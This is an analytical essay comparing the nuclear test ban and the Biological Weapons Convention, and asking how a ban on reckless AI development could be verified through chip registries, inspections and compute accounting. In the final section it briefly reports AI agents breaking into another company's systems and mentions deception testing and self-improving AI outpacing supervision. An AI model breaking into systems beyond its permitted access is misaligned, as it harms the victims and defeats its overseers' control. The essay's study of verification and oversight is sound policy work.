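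On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft and that no amendment would make it acceptable. He said it would do little to catch cheats, who could work at undeclared sites or clean up before a visit, and might give other countries false confidence that cheats were complying. He also said it would "put national security and confidential business information at risk". American drug companies feared that visitors would learn about valuable strains and production methods. Defence officials feared that declarations and visits would show an enemy which diseases American vaccines and detectors could not handle.

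These complaints conflict, since more intrusive checks would catch more cheats but also reveal more secrets. The United States had caused some of the weakness itself. Under President Clinton, its negotiators had tried to limit the visits and keep many biodefence sites out of the declarations. Other countries also weakened the text. China wanted to make investigations harder to start, and Iran wanted the protocol to loosen Western controls on exports of biological equipment.

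Six weeks after the rejection, *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, including the copy of a Soviet germ bomb and the mock anthrax factory that Russia still complains about. Inspectors visiting these projects would have seen work that looked very much like an offensive programme, and that prospect may have made American officials warier of any inspections.

The talks worked by consensus, so any one country could block a decision. Guthrie points out that without this rule the other countries could have carried on, and several wanted to. In December 2001 the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference then under way was suspended for a year. The mandate still formally exists, but the negotiators have never resumed their work.

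### How much an imperfect check is worth

Supporters of the protocol agreed that it would miss some violations, but argued that it would make cheating riskier and more expensive. A country that cheated would have to either declare its laboratory and receive visitors, or hide it. If other countries discovered a hidden laboratory, the failure to declare it would itself be a breach. They would not have to prove what the fermenters were for, which is the hardest part of showing that a country has violated the Convention.

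Suppose that each declared site has a 5 percent chance of a visit in any year, and that inspectors find something suspicious on one in ten visits to a site doing banned work. Over ten years, a programme with one site would have about a 5 percent chance of arousing suspicion, while a programme with ten sites would have a 39 percent chance. Random visits are therefore far more likely to raise suspicion about a large programme like the Soviet one than about a small one, and these odds might well deter a government planning a large arsenal.

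The figure of one in ten is a guess, and Al Hakam shows how easily a weapons site can go undetected during a visit. Trial inspections that Britain and other countries ran at their own plants in the 1990s were more encouraging in that they showed companies could protect commercial secrets by covering equipment or keeping visitors out of certain rooms. But these hosts were cooperative and had nothing illegal to hide, and someone violating the ban could use the same precautions to conceal a weapon.

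The American objection is strongest if governments would treat a clean report as proof of innocence and relax. They wouldn't have to, and American intelligence would have kept watching the same countries with or without a protocol. Guthrie calls "how much verification is enough?" a policy question and notes that doubling spending on verification doesn't double confidence. In 2001 the United States compared the protocol with a system that would reliably catch cheats, but the actual alternative was no inspections at all. The case for rejecting the protocol therefore depended much more on the risk that it might expose secrets than on the chance that inspectors would miss violations.

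### Russia's complaint of 2022

For two decades after 2001, members met to discuss subjects such as laboratory safety and codes of conduct, but did not negotiate on verification. In 2006 they set up a three-person secretariat. The Convention's weakness became obvious when Russia used its complaints procedures.

Soon after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had paid to modernise and secure many of these laboratories, under a programme that began as an effort to prevent the misuse of Soviet-era germs and expertise. The United States and Ukraine said the laboratories studied disease for public health.

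In September Russia called a meeting of the Convention's members in Geneva, the first such consultation since Cuba's in 1997. The United States and Ukraine answered Russia's questions at length, but the members could not agree on a conclusion. In October Russia took its complaint to the Security Council and asked it to set up a commission of its fifteen members to investigate. A UN disarmament official told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

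On 2 November the Russian proposal received only two of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto. Most of the ten abstaining members were apparently unconvinced by the evidence.

The accusation was defeated, but Russia was still repeating it in 2026. An inspectorate that other countries trusted could have visited the laboratories and published its findings. In the protocol talks, inspections had mostly seemed a burden on suspected countries, but the Ukrainian case shows that a country can also need them to clear its name.

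### Four years of talks about further talks

In December 2022, a month after the Security Council vote, the Convention's members put verification back on their agenda. Their review conference set up a working group to strengthen the Convention "in all its aspects". The group had seven topics and 60 days of meetings over four years, and it could decide only by consensus.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its Brazilian chairman circulated that October, proposes another working group rather than inspections. The new group would be open to all members and spend about 20 days a year developing "concrete compliance and verification measures". It would consider compulsory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, rapid investigations of alleged violations and a permanent organisation. The draft leaves open whether any of this would be legally binding.

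The draft also suggests enlarging the secretariat from four people to seven. The new verification group would cost about $600,000 a year, according to Guthrie, or roughly 30 percent of the Convention's budget. By comparison, the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has around 500 employees.

Delegates have made more progress on scientific advice. The Convention has no permanent body to tell members what new techniques make possible. Under the proposed system, a small committee of experts, acting as individuals, would prepare reports, and a larger group open to every member would discuss them. Temporary groups could study particular subjects. By August 2026 delegates had agreed that the larger group would report every year instead of every five years.

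Even if everyone accepted this package, inspections would be a long way off. The new verification group would report to the review conference expected in 2032, and members might begin negotiating a treaty only after that. Delegates at the December 2025 session said that a permanent organisation was at least a decade away.

Guthrie names Russia and Iran as the two countries that have blocked agreement. In December 2024 Russia stopped a plan for a special conference to set up the scientific body and a similar one for international aid, using an interpretation of the group's mandate that very few others accepted. It also reduced the members' annual meetings in 2023, 2024 and 2025 to formalities by objecting to the rules on observers. In December 2025, when the group hoped to finish early, Russia spoke more often than any other delegation. On the third day the group got through about a page and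 a half of a 29-page draft. Guthrie could not tell whether Russia cared about the details or was deliberately using up time.

Iran's objections are more about substance. It has long opposed export controls and sanctions that make it harder to buy biological equipment, and it insists on equal treatment for all seven topics. Many developing countries share its objection to export controls. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists this issue among the most contested, because supplier countries want to keep the right to refuse sales that might help someone make weapons.

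Members also disagree about whether every verification measure must be legally binding or whether some could be voluntary, according to *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (Guthrie, 2026). China called for a binding protocol in November 2025. Insisting on binding rules can delay all the measures, because a new treaty takes years to negotiate and ratify. Willing countries could start practice inspections at once, and the draft encourages them to do so.

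At the August 2026 session, the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures (Guthrie 2026, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*). It alone objected to donations from bodies that are not members of the Convention, such as the European Union. These obstacles were smaller than its 2001 veto, but they suggest that a future American government might not accept binding inspections even if Russia and Iran did.

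By the end of that session the delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text, but any country could still go back on any paragraph until the group adopted the whole report. The chairman had already set aside several of the hardest questions, including whether future bodies must also work by consensus. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were privately wondering whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 the obvious choice, but it covers only the use of biological weapons, so it could support investigations of attacks but not of secret production.

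The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to settle what remained.

### An AI system that everyone can trust

The only new idea about verification from a major power came from the United States. On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised people who followed the subject, because the United States had resisted verification for 24 years. Several of them, including Fluegel (2025) at the Carnegie Endowment, sketched ways AI might help.

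The government published no plan. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a long-standing observer of the Convention, reports that the United States submitted no paper to the working group that December. Instead it held a lunchtime event on 15 December with Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control. The first question listed on the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?", though the flyer also promised to discuss AI's role in verification.

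DiNanno suggested that AI could help countries fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification at the end without connecting it to AI. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how to test such a system and keep people's confidence in it, the speakers avoided the question. The Trench concluded that Trump had no concrete system in mind.

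The idea has some merit. UNSCOM found Iraq's programme by comparing suppliers' records with hospitals' needs, and AI could make such comparisons across many countries and products at once. It could also compare a country's declarations with its scientific publications and with satellite pictures. This would reduce the work of analysing evidence, but it would not give anyone a right to collect it. Someone would still have to supply the records, and a government that refuses inspectors could also withhold or falsify data.

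Trust would be another difficulty. Guthrie asks whether countries would believe a system whose reasoning nobody could follow, and whether a shared system trained on secret intelligence might leak it. If the software flagged a possible violation, the accused country would surely say that the developers had biased the software. Inspectors would then have to visit the site to settle the matter, but the Convention has no inspectors.

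AI may be adding to the danger. At the opening of the August session, the chairman cited reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. On 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the working group that such tools were making biology's destructive power "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He also reminded delegates that the Convention has no means of verifying compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported.

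If Guterres is right, the protocol rejected in 2001 would detect less today than it would have then. Random visits are best at exposing programmes with many sites and a large staff, such as the Soviet Union's. AI could let a smaller group do dangerous work in one ordinary laboratory that might never appear in a national declaration, perhaps without the government's knowledge.

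## Why one ban held better than the other

No member of the Partial Test Ban Treaty has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since the treaty took effect, with the probable exception of the 1979 flash. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for two decades, and South Africa violated it on a smaller scale. The Convention did better on membership, though, with about 50% more members than the test ban, which France and China refused to join.

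Both results probably depend on how easily other countries could detect violations. When a ban is easy to monitor, governments that would otherwise cheat refuse to join. France and China could not have signed the test ban and kept testing in secret, because other countries would have noticed, so they had to refuse openly. A government that wanted biological weapons, however, could sign the Convention, gain goodwill and continue its program in secret.

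The bans also differed in other ways that could explain their records.

| | Atmospheric test ban | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of violations | High. Debris and sound cross borders, and any nuclear explosion in the forbidden places is a breach | Low. Equipment has peaceful uses, and a breach depends on its purpose |
| Value of what states gave up | Moderate for the superpowers in 1963, high for France and China | Low for the United States, high for the people who ran the Soviet programme |
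| Harm to the violator itself | Near certain but small, since fallout also lands at home | Uncertain, since an accident or epidemic might strike at home |
| Permitted substitutes | Underground tests | Defensive research |
| Penalties | Rivals could resume testing on three months' notice | A complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto |

Harm to the violator did little to enforce either ban. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004) lists the risk of infecting friendly forces among the main drawbacks of biological weapons. But the Soviet government continued its programme even after the anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk.

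Under the two bans, countries could still test nuclear weapons underground and do defensive research on germs. Defensive research is excellent cover for offensive research, but nobody could use an underground test as cover for a test in the open air.

### When a ban can hold without inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) combines several of these differences in one model. One state might arm in secret, and a rival watches it. In each period the rival proposes a settlement of their dispute. The first state can accept and then secretly spend money on a new weapon, which would let it demand better terms later. Under an arms control deal, it gets better terms at once in return for not arming. If the rival catches it cheating, the deal ends and both states go back to what they would do without one, which may mean an arms race or a war.

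If the rival has only unilateral monitoring, such as satellites and spies, a deal is possible exactly when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The right-hand side is the value of cheating for one period. The secret work costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. *G* is the gain from success, which Coe and Vaynman write as *W* − *V*, the value of being newly armed minus the value of the state's position once the deal has collapsed. The gain arrives only in the next period, so it is discounted by δ, the weight on the future, which is a little below 1.

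The left-hand side is the deterrent. *S* is the joint gain from keeping the deal, so it is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance and later take away. The cheat loses the reward if the rival detects unsuccessful work, which happens with probability τ. It also loses the reward if the work succeeds, because a newly armed state will reveal its weapon to bargain with it.

Suppose that δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, *S* = 2 and *k* = 0.05. If the state would gain *G* = 6 from success, cheating is worth 0.95 × 0.1 × 6 − 0.05, or 0.52. When the rival detects 95 percent of unsuccessful attempts, the deterrent is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9) × 2, or 1.81, so the state complies. When the rival detects only 5 percent, the deterrent falls to 0.28, which is less than 0.52, so the state cheats.

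With these numbers, the ban holds once τ reaches about 0.19, so monitoring does not have to be close to perfect. At that level, a state that kept cheating would still have a 37 percent chance of getting its weapon before its rival found out, compared with 69 percent at τ = 0.05.

If success brings a gain of only 2, cheating is worth 0.14, which is less than 0.28, so even the ban with almost no chance of detecting cheating holds. American officials reasoned similarly when they accepted the Convention without inspections. They did not think they could catch the Soviet Union cheating, but they thought it had little to gain from it.

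The numbers are invented, and in the full model *S* and *G* can't be chosen separately because both depend on *V*, the cheating state's position after the treaty collapses. If that position improves by one unit and nothing else changes, *S* and *G* each fall by one. The state then has less to gain by cheating but also less to lose. The second effect is larger, so a state that would do well without the treaty is harder to hold to it.

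The basic model also assumes that only one state might cheat. In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm, so the same joint gain must deter both from cheating. The ban holds only if the two states' temptations, each divided by that state's chance of losing the reward, add up to no more than δ*S*, which is 1.90 here. For two states with *G* = 6 and good monitoring, the total is 1.09, so the ban still holds. For two states with *G* = 2 and poor monitoring, it is 1.93, so the ban narrowly fails. The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 may have made the Convention easier to sustain, since only one superpower was still tempted to cheat.

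### Recklessness, careers and empty threats

Coe and Vaynman's condition has no separate term for the harm a violator does to itself, but that harm can easily be added to *k*. Suppose secret work carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do the state 25 units of harm. The expected harm of 0.25 raises *k* from 0.05 to 0.30. For the state with *G* = 6, cheating is now worth 0.27, just below the deterrent of 0.28, so it complies even with the nearly blind ban. A reckless state that ignores the risk of an accident still values cheating at 0.52, so it cheats.

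A reckless state does not fear an accident, but it would still obey a well-monitored ban if breaking it meant losing a reward it values. When monitoring is poor, a ban relies partly on the violator's fear that an accident would harm it, which a reckless state does not have.

The Soviet programme does not fit the basic model well. Because it was secret, it gave the country almost no bargaining power, so *G* was small and the condition suggests that the Soviet Union should have complied. But Coe and Vaynman treat each state as a single decision-maker, and some of the spending benefited the people who controlled the programme. If they counted it as a gain of 0.10 instead of a cost of 0.05, cheating with *G* = 2 would be worth 0.29, slightly more than the deterrent. Koblentz argues that secrecy around biological weapons generally weakens civilian control over them, as it did in Moscow.

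The deterrent also depends on whether anyone will carry out the threat. If the reward that a rival can withdraw is worth only 0.5, even certain detection produces a deterrent of 0.48, too little to stop a state that values cheating at 0.52. The United States could threaten to resume atmospheric testing, which it stayed ready to do for 30 years, but it could not credibly threaten to resume making germ weapons it had already judged useless. It could have withdrawn other things the Soviet Union wanted, such as cooperation on nuclear cuts, but the United States wanted those cuts too, and in 1990 it protested only in private.

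The model does not include people outside the two rival states. Harm to them affects the result only if one of the governments cares about it or suffers politically for it. The condition can therefore help explain why the superpowers kept the test ban, but not why they would have wanted to protect anyone else from fallout.

### Why inspections are hard to accept

If inspections did nothing but raise τ, there would be little reason to refuse them. Coe and Vaynman show that in this case some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a rival would learn of a violation at once and could respond exactly as it would without a treaty, so it would lose nothing by signing. Both sides would also save the cost of arming.

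But the transparency–security trade-off limits how much inspection a state can safely allow. In the model, inspections must reveal enough to reassure the rival, but not so much that the rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If reassuring the rival requires revealing more than this limit allows, no treaty with inspections is possible, even when both sides would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race.

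The severity of the trade-off depends on how much access inspectors need and what other secrets they would see. To check for underground tests, inspectors would have needed to be able to go almost anywhere in the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev was hiding how few missiles he had. Britain similarly resisted inspection of its forces between the world wars because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the head of the navy did not want other countries to see the "bareness of the cupboard". Both governments were trying to hide weakness, though other countries might have taken their refusals as signs of a hidden arsenal.

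In Iraq, the office that hid weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Coe and Vaynman conclude that he obstructed inspectors to protect himself, and that the 2003 war would not have happened if inspections had not endangered him. Recordings of his meetings support the first claim well. The second is too confident, since by their own account he planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

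Careful design can sometimes reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its factories. The 1987 treaty limited inspectors' access. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. This works when the banned object has a recognisable shape or signature, but a fermenter used for weapons has neither.

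### Telling a weapon from its peaceful relatives

Nearly all technology is dual use, so that label alone does not explain why some bans are harder to monitor than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) instead compares technologies on two properties. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its peaceful one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it between uses. The second is integration, which is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology.

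Low distinguishability means a rival needs more information to detect cheating. High integration makes that information riskier to provide, because an inspector examining a widely used technology may learn about many other weapons and products. When a technology combines the two, states need intrusive inspections but find them too risky to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

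The idea was tested on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Five changed category over time, which makes 29 cases.

| Type of technology | Cases | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | 2, such as long-range rockets since 1970 | Treaties with various kinds of monitoring |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 16, such as warships and aircraft | Many treaties, with restricted inspections or none |
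| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6, such as nuclear fuel production | Some treaties, often with intrusive inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 5, such as drones, cyber weapons and biotechnology since 1953 | No treaties except the Convention |

Anti-satellite weapons are an example of the dead zone. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about other American uses of space.

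Vaynman and Volpe count the Convention as support for their theory, even though it is a treaty in the dead zone, because its lack of verification made it a flawed institution. That description of the Convention is fair, but if a missing treaty and a weak treaty both confirm the prediction, only a strong treaty could count against it. Vaynman and Volpe also did the grading themselves, presumably knowing which treaties existed.

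Chemical weapons are also hard to fit into Vaynman and Volpe's account. They class chemical technology as narrow-use because armies had few uses for the weapons, which helps them explain why states accepted inspections in 1993. Yet they also describe biological weapons as confined to specialised military units, and both technologies have huge civilian industries. Integration therefore does not clearly explain why the chemical ban has inspectors and the biological ban does not. The different value the United States placed on the two weapons explains it at least as well.

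The 29 cases do not include nuclear testing, since the entry for nuclear technology concerns the production of bomb fuel. Testing would be easy to classify, because almost nothing in civilian life resembles a nuclear explosion and few people outside the weapons laboratories needed one. The negotiators removed the remaining ambiguity by banning peaceful nuclear explosions too.

Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that states in the interwar years could have made a limit on armoured vehicles easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, but this would have done far too much damage to their economies. States gave up almost nothing by banning civilian nuclear explosions, whereas a similar ban in biology would have stopped work on vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention instead bans work according to its purpose, and NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) attributes the Convention's lack of verification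 to the difficulty of proving intent.

Monitoring can be poor because the instruments are poor or because the banned activity looks like a permitted one, and better instruments mainly help with the first problem. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited the same kind of missile in 1972 without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the missiles had changed. In the early 1960s military and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, but by the end of the decade the military ones stood in underground silos. Both changes probably helped. Better satellites would have done little for the Convention, because the weapons work it bans looks like permitted research.

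### Did the treaties ask for very much?

Good compliance may mean only that a treaty was easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised this objection in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* against scholars who had noticed that states usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment and concluded that punishment was unnecessary. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who finds no more mistakes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked the possibility that the orchestras switched to easier music.

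One measure of a treaty's difficulty is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A deeper treaty creates a bigger temptation to cheat and so needs a heavier punishment. In an example of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent, the threat of two periods of retaliation can support a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

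Downs and colleagues found that most American arms control treaties since 1945 required countries to do little they would not have done without them. A 1972 agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and its successor allowed nuclear arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s made real cuts, but by then the Soviet Union was changing so much that it might have made some of them anyway.

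In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) gives a related reason to distrust good compliance records. Governments have no incentive to negotiate seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable, so the treaties they complete will mostly be enforceable. The test ban talks are a clear example, since they succeeded only after the three governments dropped the part they could not agree how to police.

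Coe and Vaynman's model cannot resolve this objection, because they assume that the state would arm without a deal. Where that is false, the condition does not explain why the state refrains from arming.

The two bans fit the objection quite well. The Convention required only what the United States had already decided to do, and the United States complied, apart from the small store its intelligence agency kept. The Soviet Union had to give up a fast-growing programme, and it cheated. The test ban would have required the most of France and China, which refused to join. It did little to limit the superpowers' weapons development, which continued underground.

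The test ban was much deeper as a limit on fallout, though, because it probably prevented another round of tests like that of 1961 and 1962. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that a shallow treaty can bring large benefits. This is especially likely when a risk is imposed on everyone, because most of the benefit goes to people who gave up nothing. In the example of the hundred countries, a state that sacrifices 2 spares the world 100.

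A treaty can also require little sacrifice from some people in a government and a lot from others. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims: reducing arsenals, making war less likely by limiting the most dangerous weapons, and gaining an advantage over a rival. Successful treaties have usually served more than one. Eisenhower's advisers, for example, disagreed about whether a halt to testing would help or hurt the United States militarily. Such self-interest supports the sceptics' view of why states sign, but signing still involves some sacrifice.

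Other scholars have tried to separate a treaty's effect from differences between the states that join it and those that don't. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) examined an International Monetary Fund rule under which governments promise not to restrict certain international payments. An earlier study by Beth Simmons had found that accepting the rule made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein corrected for the fact that governments inclined to comply were more likely to sign, and estimated the effect at 13 points.

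Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), showing that most of the difference came from other statistical choices. With those choices held constant, the correction lowered the estimate only from 16 points to 13. They also argued that a treaty can both attract governments that already mean to comply and hold them to it years later, when breaking it has become tempting. Their study concerned payments between countries, not nuclear weapons, but the argument fits the test ban. Both superpowers were ready to stop atmospheric tests in 1963, and neither resumed them in the worst years of the early 1980s, when each was accusing the other of violations.

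The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticised also replied that exposure can deter cheating even without sanctions, because a government that expects its rivals to discover a violation expects to gain less from it. This is plausible for atmospheric tests, but research in the Soviet biological programme continued even after Western governments had confronted Gorbachev with what they knew.

Visibility may not be enough in other treaties either. Coe and Vaynman present the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 as successes for unilateral monitoring, because nobody could hide a battleship under construction. But historians cited by Downs and colleagues found that Japan broke the rules "seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely" and that the United States missed most of the violations. One Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were also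 over the limit. Spies could see that a ship existed but not its exact weight. An atmospheric test ban is easier to police than a tonnage limit because it permits no tests at all.

### Five differences and only two treaties

Comparing two treaties cannot show which of the five differences in the first table made the test ban hold better, because several of them favored it. The test ban covered an activity that was easier to see, had a better substitute and carried a more believable penalty. Any one of these might have been enough to make the ban hold, or it might have needed all three.

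Underground testing is a closer comparison. The same governments were considering the same weapons in the same year, and they banned the tests they could detect from abroad but permitted underground tests, which they could not. This is good evidence that visibility mattered. But underground tests were also the ones the weapons laboratories most wanted to keep once they had to give up the others, which is why John McCone had proposed an atmospheric ban in 1959.

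The record of compliance is more reliable for the test ban than for the Biological Weapons Convention. Other countries would almost certainly know if a member of the test ban had held a series of atmospheric tests, but they might never learn of a small biological weapons programme. The known violations of the Convention are therefore a minimum. The Convention may also have discouraged governments from starting programmes, but nobody can count how many.

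Finally, both treaties came out of the same superpower rivalry, within nine years of each other. Both superpowers kept large nuclear arsenals throughout, and neither ban required them to give up the weapons they thought their survival depended on.

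## Could a ban on reckless AI development be monitored?

Inspectors cannot measure recklessness, because it is an attitude to risk, so a ban on reckless AI development would have to forbid particular acts. Some of these would be much easier to detect than others. A rule against building AI "recklessly" would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans work according to its purpose, while a rule against all computations above a certain size would be more like the test ban.

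### What outsiders could see

Developers produce an AI model through a computation called a training run. For the largest models, this occupies a data center for weeks or months and requires thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that computing power attracts regulators because they can detect it, count it and restrict access to it. The European Union, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). But the EU relies on the developers' own figures and has no independent technical means of checking them.

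A large AI training run is harder to detect than an atmospheric nuclear explosion. Infrared images and electricity meters can reveal that a large computing centre is running, but power use alone does not distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy using readings from inside a cooperative data centre, but nobody has shown that it would do as well if the owner tried to disguise the training. The closest Cold War parallel is therefore an underground nuclear test, which was also hard to confirm without visiting the site.

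Smaller training runs are more like a hidden laboratory, because they need no special building and blend in with ordinary computing. Better algorithms are even harder to detect, because a researcher can work one out on paper. They also let developers get the same results from fewer chips. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts nuclear weapons, which require extensive infrastructure, with AI, where small laboratories also make advances.

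A company can also build its next model sooner by using its existing models to write code and run experiments. Some researchers fear that this will lead to AI systems improving themselves faster than people can supervise them. From outside, this research looks like any other work in a data center. The Soviet bioweapons programme had similar cover because Biopreparat mixed civilian and weapons work.

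Outsiders can't see when a company skips safety precautions. Its buildings and electricity bills look the same whether or not it tests if a model deceives people, or supervises the model while it runs. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model itself, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Earlier that year, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Apollo, outsiders could not have caught the problem by testing a finished model, because it arose much earlier in development.

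### How the proposed checks would work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for monitoring large-scale AI. The plan is to check both that countries use their declared chips as they say and that they have no undeclared ones. It covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would start by tracking AI chips rather than searching for secret data centers, because few companies can make the chips. The table combines their main proposals with those of Baker and colleagues.

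| Check | What it could detect | What it might expose | Readiness, according to its proponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing from the places where their owners declared them | How much computing power a country has, and roughly where | Counting by hand could start now; remote location checks need more secure chips |
| Inspected data centers | Undeclared chips, or chips that leave the site | The layout and equipment of the site | Could start now if the host agrees |
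| Checks built into chips | What the chips computed | Models, data and code, if the security fails | Unsolved technical problems; some existing chips may need replacing |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Work that differs from the declared work | The same secrets | Could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power sensors and repeat calculations | Computing time that the owner can't account for | Code and data used in the repeat calculations | Unsolved technical problems; needs computers that both sides trust |
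| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever else the staff know | Nearly ready, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Any violation | Other secrets the spies find, and the spies themselves if their government publishes the evidence | In use already, but of uncertain effectiveness |

To maintain a chip registry, inspectors would count the chips in each data center and install cameras to check that nobody removed any. Alternatively, they could verify a chip's rough location by timing the signals it exchanges with servers in known places, since the delay depends on the distance.

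Inspectors can know where the chips are without knowing what they are used for, so several of the proposals rely on accounting for the chips' computing time. A data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its operator logs the work, and inspectors confirm the entries, for instance by repeating parts of the calculations on computers that both sides trust. They then check whether the unconfirmed hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

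Suppose such a run takes 24 million chip-hours, which is all 10,000 chips for 100 days. If inspectors confirm 95 percent of the hours, the unconfirmed hours would take more than five years to add up to a forbidden run. If they confirm only half, that would take less than seven months. UN inspectors in Iraq used similar logic when they tallied growth medium.

Checks built into the chips could make the accounts more exact. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of tiny circuits on each chip count down a licensed allowance of computation. Ten thousand of these circuits would occupy less than 1 percent of the area of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. In another design, called FlexHEG, a separate secure processor monitors the chip from inside a protected case.

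Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years. In April 2026, Ansari still said on-chip metering needed research, and cited an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it. Getting it into enough chips would take another four years. If the companies started now, on-chip metering would not be in wide use before mid-2032.

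Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. The mechanisms are also easiest to introduce while a few companies dominate chipmaking, and that period may end before they are ready. Ansari argues that they do not need to be tamper-proof as long as any tampering can be detected, as with nuclear inspections.

Hardware that can switch off a country's chips would also be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also propose treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, much as the failed bioweapons protocol would have treated not declaring a laboratory.

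Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and they are the only checks in the table, apart from spying, that could reveal skipped precautions. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The Soviet bioweapons programme is a discouraging precedent because it employed tens of thousands of people, yet no senior insider reached the West until 1989. Violations at commercial AI companies may be more likely to leak, since staff change jobs often and can talk to journalists, but a secret government project would be more like the Soviet programme.

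A country can use its own intelligence agencies to monitor a ban without anyone's consent. But other countries may have trouble checking what those agencies report, and the agencies' own government may prefer not to know about a violation, as the American response to the 1979 flash suggests.

### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone for arms control, where inspectors need extensive access and states cannot safely allow it. Military and civilian AI systems will probably look alike, with any differences hidden in their code. AI is also spreading through both armed forces and economies, so an inspector who examined one system might learn about many others. They predict "insurmountable challenges" for attempts to control AI.

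As an alternative, they suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they build. They acknowledge that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. This might be acceptable for a cyberattack, but not for a catastrophe that strikes everyone.

Their prediction is mainly about separating military AI from civilian AI, which a limit on training runs would not require. Inspectors would count every large run, whatever its purpose, just as the test ban covers peaceful nuclear explosions. The difficulty would then be the economic loss, because businesses across much of the economy may want the products of large training runs. The limit would also leave the problem of integration unsolved, since the same data centers may serve banks, hospitals and armies.

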